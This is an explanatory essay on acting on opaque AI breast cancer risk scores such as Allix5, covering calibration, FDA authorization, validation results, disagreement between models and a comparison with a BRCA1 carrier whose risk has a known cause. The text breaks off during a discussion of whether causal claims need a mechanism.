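# Opaque risk predictors in medicine: deciding on prevention when a model gives no reasons

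## A risk score without reasons, and what it is used to decide

An opaque risk predictor is a learned model that outputs a person's chance of future disease without reasons its user can check. Instead of writing the rule themselves, engineers fit the model to the records of many people, some of whom later fell ill, so that its outputs match what happened to them as closely as possible. The example furthest along in practice uses mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer. A radiologist checks a mammogram for cancer that is already there, while an image-based risk score estimates, from the image alone, the chance that cancer will appear in the next few years. Similar models exist for other diseases. Sybil, from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates lung cancer risk over six years from one chest CT scan. Tempus ECG-AF, which the US Food and Drug Administration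 (FDA) cleared in 2024, uses an electrocardiogram to flag people likely to develop atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

Doctors have long looked for women at high risk of breast cancer by asking about relatives and testing for known mutations. The breast cancer scores attract interest because about 85% of women who get the disease have neither a significant family history nor a known mutation. Constance Lehman, a Harvard radiologist, gives that figure in the Radiological Society of North America's release *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026). Lehman also founded and runs Clairity, which sells the first authorized score of this kind.

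### One patient and her choices

A hypothetical 45-year-old patient has a normal mammogram and no family history of breast cancer. An AI model estimates her five-year risk of breast cancer at 3.4%. Her doctor can find nothing on the image to explain the estimate and cannot tell her why it is 3.4% rather than 1%. When is it reasonable to act on a score only because there is good evidence that it predicts well?

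Her 3.4% is an absolute risk, the chance that a person develops the disease within a stated time. Of 1,000 women with that figure, about 34 would be expected to get breast cancer within five years and about 966 would not. This holds only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that predicted risk matches observed risk, so that about 3 in 100 people given a 3% risk develop the disease. Discrimination, a separate property, is how often the model ranks a person who develops the disease above one who does not. Researchers report it as the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Breast cancer models score well below 1. In a comparison by Arasu and colleagues, cited in the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, five mammogram models scored between 0.63 and 0.67, against 0.61 for a conventional risk calculator.

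A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If a programming error doubled every woman's estimated risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a woman whose real risk was 1.7% would be told it was 3.4%. Calibration matters at least as much as ranking for a patient who has to use the number to make a decision.

A preventive intervention is anything done to a person without the disease, either to avert it or to catch it early. The interventions she could choose differ greatly in how burdensome they are and in whether they can be reversed.

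She can carry on with ordinary mammograms alone and change her mind next year. If she is one of the 34, she may lose the chance of an earlier diagnosis. Drinking less alcohol and exercising more also belong near this end, since they are cheap, safe and good for her anyway.

She can add magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to her mammograms and stop after any scan, but what follows from a scan may not be reversible. MRI produces more false alarms than mammography (National Cancer Institute, *BRCA Gene Changes*), and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy. More scanning also leads to overdiagnosis, the finding of a disease that would never have harmed the person. A woman with an overdiagnosed cancer will probably be treated for it, and neither she nor her doctor will ever learn that she did not need the treatment. "People can get hurt in that process," H. Gilbert Welch of Brigham and Women's Hospital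 told *The New York Times*. The health journalist Gary Schwitzer reprints the passage with several similar criticisms in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (2026).

She can take a risk-reducing drug, which at her age would most likely be tamoxifen, usually taken as a daily pill for five years. She can stop taking it, but a blood clot, one of its rare harms, can do lasting damage. According to the National Cancer Institute, the FDA approved tamoxifen and a related drug, raloxifene, for women whose personal and family medical history puts them at elevated risk. She does not quite fit that description, because her family history is blank and only the image marks her as high-risk. Kenny Lin, a family doctor whom Schwitzer quotes, points out that the trials of these drugs chose participants by clinical risk assessment, and that they showed fewer breast cancer diagnoses but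 not fewer deaths.

Or she can have both breasts removed. This surgery is irreversible, can cause bleeding and infection, and does not bring her risk to zero, because some breast tissue always remains. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers that writes widely used guidelines, does not recommend this surgery for a raised image-based score. The options listed in Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Updates Breast Cancer Guidelines to Include AI-Based Risk Assessment* (2026) are MRI or ultrasound, a discussion of drugs or lifestyle changes, and a later reassessment of risk.

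The further she goes from scan to surgery, the more a wrong score harms her and the less of that harm can be undone. But even with a perfectly calibrated model, if 1,000 women with a five-year risk of 3.4% all had their breasts removed, about 966 of them would not have developed cancer in those five years without the surgery. So doubts about the model are not the only reason against operating on her.

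### A woman whose doctor can say why

A second healthy woman, also 45, carries a harmful variant of the gene BRCA1. Her doctor can explain why her risk of breast cancer is high. Cells use the protein that BRCA1 encodes to repair damaged DNA, and she inherited one faulty copy of the gene. According to the National Cancer Institute, more than 60% of women with a harmful change in BRCA1 or the related gene BRCA2 develop breast cancer during their lives, compared with about 13% of women in general. Enhanced screening and preventive surgery are both standard options for her.

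The two women differ in the size of their risk as well as in whether a reason is given for it, so comparing them does not show that the reason is what makes surgery acceptable for the carrier and not for the first woman. Kotsopoulos, Apostol and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk of Breast Cancer According to Mutation Type and Position*, followed 3,677 BRCA1 carriers who had never had breast or ovarian cancer and were 38 years old on average when they enrolled. Within five years, 8.4% had developed breast cancer. For carriers aged 41 to 50, NEJM Journal Watch reports an incidence, from an earlier cohort, of 28 cases per 1,000 women per year, or roughly 13% over five years. The carrier's five-year risk is therefore between two and a half and four times the first woman's 3.4%, and it stays high for decades.

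To find out how much the reason itself matters, we would have to compare the carrier with a woman whose unexplained score was also around 13%. Scores that high do occur. RSNA shows the mammograms of a 75-year-old whose score had reached 15.3, but by then she had a visible mass in her breast, so she is a poor substitute for a healthy woman with a high, unexplained score.

The carrier's doctor also knows less than it first appears. Damaged DNA repair explains why carriers as a group get more breast cancer, but the figure of 8.4% can't be derived from it. Kotsopoulos and colleagues got that figure by following women and counting cases. They found no significant difference in risk between types of mutation, so describing the genetic fault more closely did not make the estimate more precise. Some carriers never get cancer, and no test can identify them beforehand. Both women's risk figures come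 from what happened to other people, though the carrier also has an explanation of the cause.

### Secrecy, complexity and missing causes

People who call a model a black box may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

One kind of opacity is secrecy. A company may keep its model a trade secret, so that even experts outside the company cannot examine it. The FDA's (2025) order authorizing Clairity's score required a technical description of the algorithm in the company's software documentation. For the product's labeling, it required test results, known limitations and warnings, but not the model. Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to remove, because the owner can publish the model.

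Publishing a model does not make it less complex. In the study that RSNA describes, Lehman and colleagues ran an open-source model on 158,807 mammograms. Outsiders can download such a model and inspect every number in it, but they still cannot follow how it gets from an image to a risk, because the output depends on the whole image through a huge number of small arithmetic steps. Lehman told MedTech Dive that Clairity's model extracts cues that "the human eye can't see, the human brain can't process."

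The remaining complaint is that nobody knows the mechanism, the chain of causes by which a factor leads to a disease. The mechanism can be unknown even when the calculation is simple. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, a review, reports that breast density and the texture of the tissue on a mammogram correlate with later cancer. The correlation alone does not show whether dense tissue causes the cancers or accompanies something else that does.

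The older risk calculators show that a model can be open to one of these complaints without the others. The Gail model, which US doctors have used for decades, turns a woman's answers to a short questionnaire into a five-year risk. Its formula is public, and a doctor can work through it and see which answer raised the result. One question asks how many breast biopsies the woman has had. Biopsies don't cause cancer, but having had one means that her breast once looked suspicious, and the formula contains nothing about what lay behind the suspicion. The Gail model is therefore neither secret nor complex, but for some of its inputs it gives no more of a mechanism than the AI score does.

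If the lack of a known cause were enough to rule out acting on a score, doctors would have to give up the Gail model too, and few would accept that. But a doctor who moves from the questionnaire to an image-based score loses the ability to catch a mistake in a single case. If a clerk records two sisters with breast cancer for a woman who has no sisters, the doctor can spot the error and recalculate her risk, but if an unusual machine setting raises an image-based score from 2% to 3.4%, the doctor can't tell from the score. The FDA listed inconsistent output due to differences in equipment and image quality among the risks of such software, along with over-reliance on the result. It required the manufacturer to test the software across machines and patient positions beforehand and monitor it afterwards. These measures protect patients on average, but the doctor still has to take each patient's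 result on trust.

### From authorization to direct sale

On 30 May 2025, the FDA authorized Allix5, which Clairity sells as Clairity Breast. It did so through the "de novo" route, which is for types of device with no predecessor on the market. The FDA described it as a prescription device that gives the percentage probability of breast cancer within five years of a screening mammogram. The score is not for diagnosing or detecting cancer, it does not come with recommendations for care, and doctors are not to use it as the sole basis for a decision. The radiologist should finish reading the mammogram before looking at the score. The FDA required the company to show that the score had adequate discrimination and calibration, overall and in relevant subgroups of patients, but not that women who receive it live longer or do better in any other way.

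Clinical use began in February 2026 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The test cost a couple of hundred dollars and no insurer covered it then, according to Axios' *Beth Israel starts using AI-driven tool to spot breast cancer risk* (2026). Centers in Colorado and Atlanta were next, according to Zapp's *A Revolution in Breast Cancer Prevention Is Underway* (2026), written for the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, which helped fund the product.

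The larger step came in April 2026, when it became public that the NCCN had included image-based scores in its screening guideline. A woman whose five-year risk is 1.7% or more now counts as at increased risk, and she and her doctor may "consider" MRI. The wording matters because insurers typically pay for an MRI that a report recommends but may not pay for one that it only suggests considering, according to DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening*, an account independent of the company. DenseBreast-info also thinks 1.7% is too low and would prefer about 3% for most women under 60. The invented patient's risk is above both figures, so the disagreement over the action threshold, the risk above which doctors offer an intervention, does not affect her case, but she still has to decide whether an unexplained number is a good enough reason to act.

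By the autumn she could have got the test without going through her own doctor. Everlywell, a digital health company, was selling it for $249, without a doctor's order, to women who had had a mammogram in the past year, Lin writes in the passage that Schwitzer reprints. The FDA had authorized it as a prescription device. The report sorts women into average risk (below 1.7%), intermediate risk (1.7% to 3%) and high risk (above 3%). Her score would put her in the high-risk group. The report then refers her to her primary care doctor to discuss what to do. That doctor may have little guidance, because imaging centers may not yet have a consistent policy for recommending MRI based on a score that a patient has bought herself, as DenseBreast-info notes in its guide to AI screening tools.

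On 24 November 2026 a second company, DeepHealth, announced FDA clearance for Mammo Risk, which estimates risk over three, four and five years. Unlike Clairity's product, it works on 3D mammograms, which more than 90% of US mammography facilities can now take, as Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports. The decision on Clairity's software had created the category, so DeepHealth could use the ordinary 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. From 1 January 2027 doctors will have a billing code for image-based risk scores. The American Medical Association created it to track how often doctors use the scores and to gather evidence on whether insurers should pay for them.

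## How the score is made and what it says about one person

### From four images to a percentage

Clairity's Allix5 uses the four standard images of a screening mammogram, which show each breast from above and at an angle from the side. They must be ordinary 2D images from one of two Hologic machines. The model requires no other input, so it doesn't consider what a woman reports about her family history or earlier biopsies. It sends a percentage to the clinic's record system. Most of what is publicly known about the model comes from the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in full on its page about the product, *Allix5* (2025).

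The summary calls Allix5 a deep learning model without describing its internal design, but the general procedure is standard. A digital image is a grid of brightness values. A deep network passes these values through many layers of arithmetic, each using the results of the previous one, to produce a single number. That number depends on millions of adjustable settings called weights. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary, and so is the output. Engineers feed in an old mammogram whose outcome they know, measure how far the output was from that outcome, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over hundreds of thousands of mammograms. Engineers don't specify features such as dense tissue or specks of calcium. If a pattern in the image helps predict cancer, the weights come to respond to it, whether or not radiologists have a name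 for it.

The training mammograms came from 22 US sites, but their number is unclear. Innolitics lists 485,746 exams in its panel of facts about the device. The FDA's table of the training data adds up to 365,916, whether summed by age or by breast density, and the summary gives no total that would explain the gap. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the FDA's table. About a fifth of those exams were of women under 50.

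### Missing and late diagnoses

A network can learn only from recorded outcomes. In training, a mammogram counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed breast cancer within five years. It counted as negative if later mammograms were clear or if the records showed no such biopsy. Some negative labels can therefore be wrong, because if a woman moves away and is diagnosed elsewhere, her old clinic may have no record of the biopsy.

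Doctors also don't know when a cancer began, only that it was before the biopsy and probably after the last clear exam. In the validation study, which tested the finished model, the statisticians therefore replaced the yes-or-no label with a probability that the woman had cancer by the five-year mark. The probability was 1 if a biopsy had confirmed cancer by then, and 0 if she had a clear exam five or more years after the mammogram. Everyone else got a value in between. For example, a woman screened in 2012 whose records stop after a clear mammogram in 2015 may or may not have developed cancer by 2017. If she instead had no exams from 2015 until 2019 and was then diagnosed, her cancer could have begun before or after the five-year mark. The statisticians estimated these probabilities from the intervals between clear exams and diagnoses.

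Of the 77,511 exams in the study, 1,723 (2.2%) were followed by a recorded cancer within five years. This correction raises the average five-year risk to about 3.2%. A model that treated every woman with incomplete records as healthy would have underestimated risk by about a third.

### What the validation study found

Clairity tested Allix5 on old mammograms from 44,112 patients at five sites in Georgia, Texas and California, none of which had supplied training data. Many women contributed several exams, so the 1,723 exams followed by cancer represent fewer than 1,723 women. The AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.72). The goal was 0.64, based on how well the older risk calculators perform.

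That result includes women who already had cancer. In 439 of the exams, the radiologist saw something suspicious and a biopsy confirmed cancer within 90 days. These exams make up about a quarter of the positives and are easy for a model because the tumor is already in the image. Without them, the AUC was 0.66, or about two correct rankings in three. This lower figure applies to the invented patient because her mammogram was normal.

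To check calibration, the statisticians divided the exams into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared each group's average prediction with its corrected cancer rate. These are the figures for five of the groups, in percent.

| Group, by predicted risk | Predicted, all exams | Observed, all exams | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
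| Lowest tenth | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Fifth | 1.99 | 2.54 | 1.99 | 2.34 |
| Eighth | 3.63 | 4.31 | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| Ninth | 4.48 | 4.94 | 4.45 | 4.24 |
| Highest tenth | 9.05 | 9.19 | 8.65 | 5.73 |

The invented patient's 3.4% is close to the average prediction in the eighth group. Among women in that group without a current cancer, the model predicted 3.61% and about 3.75% developed the disease. So for women in general, a score near hers roughly matches the share who develop the disease.

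The evidence is weaker for women her age. The study included 20,156 exams of women under 50, of which 249 were followed by cancer. The FDA concluded that the study had not demonstrated acceptable calibration for this age group, women over 65, Asian women or women with breast implants. Excluding current cancers, the AUC for women under 50 was 0.64 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.67), so the study does not show that the model outperforms the benchmark for them.

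The FDA's possible reasons for a failed test include too few cancers to give a clear result, the number of tests, and a real lack of effectiveness. Too few cancers seems an unlikely explanation for the under-50s. The statisticians had set in advance the largest calibration error they would tolerate. After they removed the current cancers, the measured error in this age group was larger than would be usual if the true error were exactly at that limit. The summary does not give the direction of the error at each level of risk, so her doctor cannot correct for it.

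Implants are a clearer case of too little data. Only 21 of the 1,738 exams of women with implants were followed by cancer. The AUC was 0.73, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.87, so the model could be useful or poor for these women. According to the label, nobody has demonstrated the device's effectiveness in them. The main list of limitations has no such statement about women under 50, and doctors have to look for those results in the detailed performance data.

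The results for Black women also depend on whether current cancers are included. The FDA counted the model's acceptable calibration in Black patients as a benefit, since the older calculators, built mostly on data from white women, tend to do worse for them. With all exams included, the AUC for Black women was 0.67 and the model passed the calibration test. Without current cancers, the AUC was 0.63, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.66, and the model no longer passed. The claimed benefit is therefore best supported when the population includes women whose cancer the radiologist was about to find anyway.

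### The unreliable top of the scale

The last row of the table shows the reason for a warning on the label. In the highest tenth, the model overestimated risk by about half among women who did not already have cancer on the day of the mammogram. It predicted that 8.65% of them would develop cancer, and 5.73% did. The highest tenth looks almost perfectly calibrated when all exams are counted, with 9.05% predicted and 9.19% observed, but many of those cancers were already there on the day of the mammogram.

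The label therefore advises caution with any score above 5% and warns that high scores "may tend to significantly overestimate risk, particularly scores above 10%." The FDA did not think this overestimation would do much harm. A woman whose real risk is 6% is above the guideline thresholds for extra screening whether the model reports 6% or 9%.

That reasoning works for an MRI, where the only question is whether she is above the threshold. It works less well for a drug or an operation, where the size of the risk has to be weighed against the harm of the treatment. A woman told that her risk is 12% might well ask about surgery, but the model overestimates risk most in that range. This overestimation also affects the comparison with the BRCA1 carrier, whose five-year risk was between 8% and 13%. A woman with an unexplained Allix5 score of 13% would not be her equal in risk, because the real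 risk for women with such scores is probably much lower than 13%.

### Would she get the same score tomorrow?

A second mammogram on the same day would differ slightly in positioning and exposure. Clairity simulated this by altering 102 exams in ten ways each, using the variation between real repeat visits as a guide. The exams' ranking by score barely changed. On average, a woman's score varied by 17.5% of its value, which would be about 0.6 percentage points either way for a score of 3.4%. In another test, the company swapped one of the four images for a different valid image from the same exam, and the score moved by an average of 0.43 points.

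Variation of that size would matter little for a woman at 1% or 6%. The invented patient is only 0.4 points above the 3% threshold that some guidelines use, so another mammogram could put her below it with no change in her breasts.

### Who counts as a woman like her

Her 3.4% means about 34 expected cancers per 1,000 women like her. According to the FDA's summary, these are women with similar "AI-identified mammography features and characteristics." The model groups women by features that neither she nor her doctor can name.

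Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to countless groups, the frequency of an event differs from group to group, and the statistics don't determine which group to use. In *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn supposed that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite choices for an Englishman with consumption who is deciding whether to go. One could look for data on consumptive Englishmen, but that group also divides into young and old, and into mild and severe cases.

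The invented patient has the same difficulty with her family history. Imagine 1,000 women who all score 3.4%. Half of them have an affected relative, and 25 of those 500 develop cancer, or 5%. Of the other 500, only 9 do, or 1.8%. The total is 34 in 1,000, so the score is perfectly calibrated, yet it is much too high for every woman without a family history and much too low for every woman with one. (These figures are made up. The real split could be far smaller.)

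Her doctor cannot tell from the score whether her lack of family history is a reason to lower the 3.4%. The FDA requires a warning that doctors should consider other clinical information, but the warning doesn't include a way to combine that information with the score. If the network has picked up some trace of inherited risk from the image, the score already partly reflects her family history, and lowering it would count that history twice. With the Gail model, a doctor can see that the formula includes close relatives and not adjust for them again. To adjust this score, the doctor would need a study of women with the same score and no family history.

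The number still means something for an individual. Every medical risk figure, including the BRCA1 carrier's, is a group frequency, and insurers and doctors regularly make good decisions with such figures. The difference with an opaque score is that the patient can't inspect the group she has been placed in.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

If the model defines the group a woman belongs to, two models may put her in different groups and give her different risks without either being wrong. Suppose that coarse tissue texture and a visible difference between the breasts each occur in half of all women, independently of each other. Within five years, 0.5% of women with neither feature get cancer, compared with 1.5% of women with exactly one and 4.5% of women with both. A model that uses only texture will give 3% to women with coarse tissue and 1% to the rest, and one that uses only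 asymmetry will give 3% to women with asymmetrical breasts and 1% to the rest. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and they have the same AUC. But a woman with coarse tissue and symmetrical breasts gets 3% from the first and 1% from the second, while the rate among women who match her on both features is 1.5%.

In the best-known demonstration with real patients, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) used 19 techniques to predict heart disease risk from the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England. The models performed about equally well across the whole population, with AUC-type scores of about 0.87, but their predictions for individuals differed widely. For patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3, a standard British calculator, a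 random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and a neural network predicted risks between 2.4% and 7.2%. More than half of the patients whom QRISK3 placed above 7.5% would have fallen below that threshold under another model.

Modelers can fix one cause of this disagreement. Some of the machine-learning models treated patients who had left the records as if they had stayed healthy, and so underestimated risk. The Allix5 validation study was designed to avoid this error. It helps explain why the random forest and the neural network both predicted lower risk than QRISK3, but it doesn't explain all the variation, since Li and colleagues also found that models of the same type gave different predictions.

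Even a single method can give one person several risk estimates. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) proposes a way to measure this. The modeler draws a new random sample from the original patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and rebuilds the model. Repeating this, say, 1,000 times gives 1,000 predictions for each patient, and their spread shows how much the predicted risk depends on which patients were in the data. Riley and Collins found that the spread is often considerable, especially when the original dataset is small. Allix5's dataset was large, which should reduce the spread. But Clairity's reproducibility tests varied the images and kept the model fixed, so they do not show how a woman's score would change if Allix5 were retrained.

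For mammograms, the most direct comparison comes from two British screening sites. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran four models on the same 112,621 normal mammograms. Within five years, 1,225 cancers followed. The models were Mirai, a freely available academic model first developed with mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, and three commercial models from iCAD, ScreenPoint Medical and Google. By agreement with the companies, the paper does not reveal which result belongs to which model. AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. When each model flagged the 4% of women with its highest scores, the best two caught 241 and 236 of the future cancers, a difference easily explained by chance. But many of the cancers were caught by only one model. For women with those cancers, the offer of an extra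 scan would have depended on which model their clinic used.

Rothwell and colleagues compared which women each model ranked highest. They did not measure how far apart two models' percentages for the same woman would be. *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) gives some idea of how far percentages can differ on average. It compared Mirai with three questionnaire-based calculators on 12,308 women in the Mayo Clinic's biobank, 250 of whom developed breast cancer within five years. Mirai ranked the women at least as well as the calculators did. It predicted about 260 cancers in total, and the BCSC calculator, from a US screening research consortium, predicted about 180. Mirai came closer to the true total, though it overestimated the risk of women in the lower half of the risk range.

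In the same study, Mirai overpredicted invasive cancers, with only 68 observed for every 100 expected. The main reason seems to be that its risk figure also includes cancers that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, which made up about 30% of the 250 cases. A patient who hears "3.4% risk of breast cancer" probably thinks of invasive cancer.

Risk models disagreed with each other before AI. Akalin (2026) notes in *Clinical concordance between the Gail and Tyrer–Cuzick breast cancer risk models* that the two questionnaires can place the same woman in different risk categories because they use different information about her. When the results differ, her doctor can look for the question that caused the difference and judge whether it matters in her case. With two image-based scores, the doctor can compare only the numbers. Rothwell and colleagues mention combining models as an option. Averaging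 several would make the result depend less on the choice of product, but it would still give the doctor no reason for the score.

### How scores change before a diagnosis

A single score reflects one exam, but most women have earlier mammograms to compare it with. In the study of 158,807 mammograms by Lehman and colleagues, 817 of the 54,014 women had a cancer diagnosis within a year of their last mammogram. RSNA reports that the median score of these women rose from 2.1 about six years earlier to 6.6 at the last exam, most steeply in the final two years. The median for cancer-free women stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer* reports a fitted trend of 1.13 points a year for the women with cancer and 0.09 for those without. *Mammography Study Shows Dynamic Changes of AI Risk Scores* (Hall, 2026) reports that the model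 was Mirai, so the figures do not carry over directly to Allix5.

Six years before diagnosis, the two groups were almost indistinguishable, at 2.1 and 1.8. The wide gap at the end comes partly from tumors that were already there, since 83% of the cancers were found through screening. The researchers also worked backward from a known diagnosis, which a doctor cannot do. To use a rising score, a doctor needs to know how many women with the same rise stay healthy, and that cannot be worked out from medians. The 75-year-old whose last score was 15.3 had earlier scores of 2.0, 2.1, 3.4 and 3.6, and the 3.4 came three years before her diagnosis. Her scores are a poor guide to what will happen to the invented patient, because RSNA shows them only because she got cancer, and many women who score 3.4 never do.

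Other researchers have built the earlier images into the model itself. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (2025) tested such a model on women in British Columbia. The model classed 18,839 of them, or 9%, as high-risk, meaning a five-year risk above 3%. Within five years, 4.9% of that group developed cancer, so including a woman's earlier images does not remove the uncertainty about whether she will get the disease.

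The steep rise before diagnosis makes it unclear what a high score measures. It could reflect tissue in which cancer is more likely to start, or a small cancer that the radiologist missed. There is good evidence that missed cancers are part of the explanation. In the British comparison, the best model had an AUC of 0.77 for cancers that appeared before the next routine screening and 0.69 for later ones. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, tested tumor-detection software on Swedish mammograms that radiologists had judged normal. One such program predicted the cancers that appeared before the next screening as well as Mirai did, both with an AUC of 0.76. A model that was trained only on normal mammograms and also took tissue texture into account did better, with an AUC of 0.81.

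In another Swedish study, described in RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance*, the best of three detection programs flagged 39.3% of cancers two years before diagnosis and 19.7% six years before, at a setting that also flags 10% of women without cancer. At six years, it therefore flagged future patients only about twice as often as women without cancer. The invented patient's 3.4% could come from a tiny tumor, the makeup of her tissue or both, and the percentage doesn't show which.

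## What knowing the cause would add

Both women's risk figures come from counting cases, so the BRCA1 carrier's percentage is not better supported just because the cause is known. *Lopsided Skepticism* (2018), a conference paper on mechanisms in clinical medicine, argues that doctors need to understand mechanisms for other tasks, such as evaluating research reports, choosing treatments and judging whether a treatment has had an effect. BRCA1 is a good test of this claim because biologists know fairly well what the gene does.

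### What the carrier's doctor can do

DNA breaks from time to time in every cell, and the most dangerous breaks go through both strands. The BRCA1 protein helps a cell repair such a break accurately by copying the damaged stretch from an intact duplicate. A carrier of a harmful BRCA1 mutation has one working copy of the gene, which is usually enough. But if a breast cell loses its working copy, it must rely on less accurate repairs that rejoin the broken ends and often change the sequence. Errors build up, and some of them damage genes that limit cell growth.

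If she develops cancer, her doctors can use a drug that targets this fault. PARP inhibitors interfere with the repair of smaller breaks, which then turn into double-strand breaks when the cell copies its DNA. Her healthy cells can repair these because they still have a working copy of BRCA1, but cancer cells that have lost theirs tend to die. Laboratory researchers worked this out before trials showed that patients benefited. Knowing the mechanism has helped healthy carriers less, because no approved drug restores the missing repair. The invented patient's score gives her doctor no target, because nobody knows which process in her breast raised it.

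Knowing the mechanism also helps a doctor judge whether a trial's result applies to an unusual patient. Tamoxifen blocks the effect of estrogen on breast tissue, so it should mainly prevent cancers that need estrogen to grow. Most cancers in BRCA1 carriers lack the estrogen receptor. A carrier's doctor has reason to suspect that tamoxifen will help her less than it helped the average woman in the trials, though only data on carriers can settle it. The invented patient's doctor should ask whether tamoxifen would help her less too, but her score is a single probability for breast cancer of any type, so it doesn't show whether the cancer she might get would depend on estrogen.

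Mistakes are easier to find when the cause is known. The carrier inherited her variant, so it should also appear in a second blood sample and almost certainly in one of her parents. If the second sample doesn't contain it, somebody has probably swapped a tube or misread a result. A mammogram score can't be checked this way, because it varies from one exam to the next even when the breast has not changed. If a second exam gave a score of 2.8%, the doctor could not tell from it whether anything was wrong with the first score.

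The carrier's relatives can use her result too. Each of her children has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the variant, and the same is nearly always true of her siblings. A sister who tests negative for it can usually go back to ordinary screening. If the invented patient's sister asks what the 3.4% means for her, the doctor can tell her little. Breast density runs partly in families, but the doctor doesn't know whether density raised the score. The sister can have her own mammogram scored, but a 20-year-old daughter won't have had one yet.

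The score offers none of this, but it works for any woman with a suitable mammogram, with or without a known mutation or affected relatives. It can also change as her breasts change, whereas her inherited genes stay the same. The account of how BRCA1 mutations cause cancer is also incomplete, because biologists cannot fully explain why carriers' cancers arise mostly in the breasts and ovaries when every cell in the body needs DNA repair.

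### London's case for doing without

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics who demand explanations from medical AI are asking for something medicine itself often lacks. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out the argument before disputing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that the drug worked, and patients benefited.

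London then considers how insisting on explanation could harm patients. If a hospital picks a simple model over an opaque one that predicts better, some patients whom the better model would have identified go unnoticed. Those patients are worse off unless the simple model benefits them in some other way. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice." Ordinary people may be inclined to agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings.

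London also argues that acting on a plausible mechanism can do harm. For much of the twentieth century, for example, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast, the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, partly because they believed that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. When researchers eventually ran trials, women who had less drastic operations survived just as long.

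London still asks for more than accuracy. He wants doctors to use a model only for the specific task on which researchers have tested it, and he wants trials that measure what happens to patients.

### The heart-rhythm trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Sudden death often comes from a chaotic rhythm in the same chambers. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would also prevent the fatal rhythm, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed them.

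The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the reasoning on patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and checked the heartbeat with a portable recorder. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 people and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to their drug or a placebo. The first step in the cardiologists' reasoning, that the drugs would reduce extra beats, therefore held for everyone in the comparison.

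The patients on the drugs died more often. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, so the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were meant to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from abnormal heart rhythm, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

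CAST supports London in two ways. A mechanism that most cardiologists found convincing led them to a treatment that killed people. The trial then gave them good reason to stop, even though it did not show how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

But the trial is also a warning about risk scores. The extra beats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that a drug that removed them would also remove the danger. Suppose the invented patient takes a drug for a year and her score falls from 3.4% to 2%. Her doctor could not conclude that her chance of cancer had fallen too, because the drug might have changed how her breast tissue looks on a mammogram without making cancer less likely to develop there.

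### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that to establish a causal claim, scientists need evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to how often the effect occurs and that a mechanism connects the two. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, examines their reasons. One is that a correlation with no plausible mechanism is probably spurious. For example, areas with more storks may have more births, but storks don't cause births. The other is historical. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers among women who had just given birth, but his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because no germ theory existed to explain it. The link between smoking and lung cancer also won full acceptance only when scientists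 understood the mechanism.

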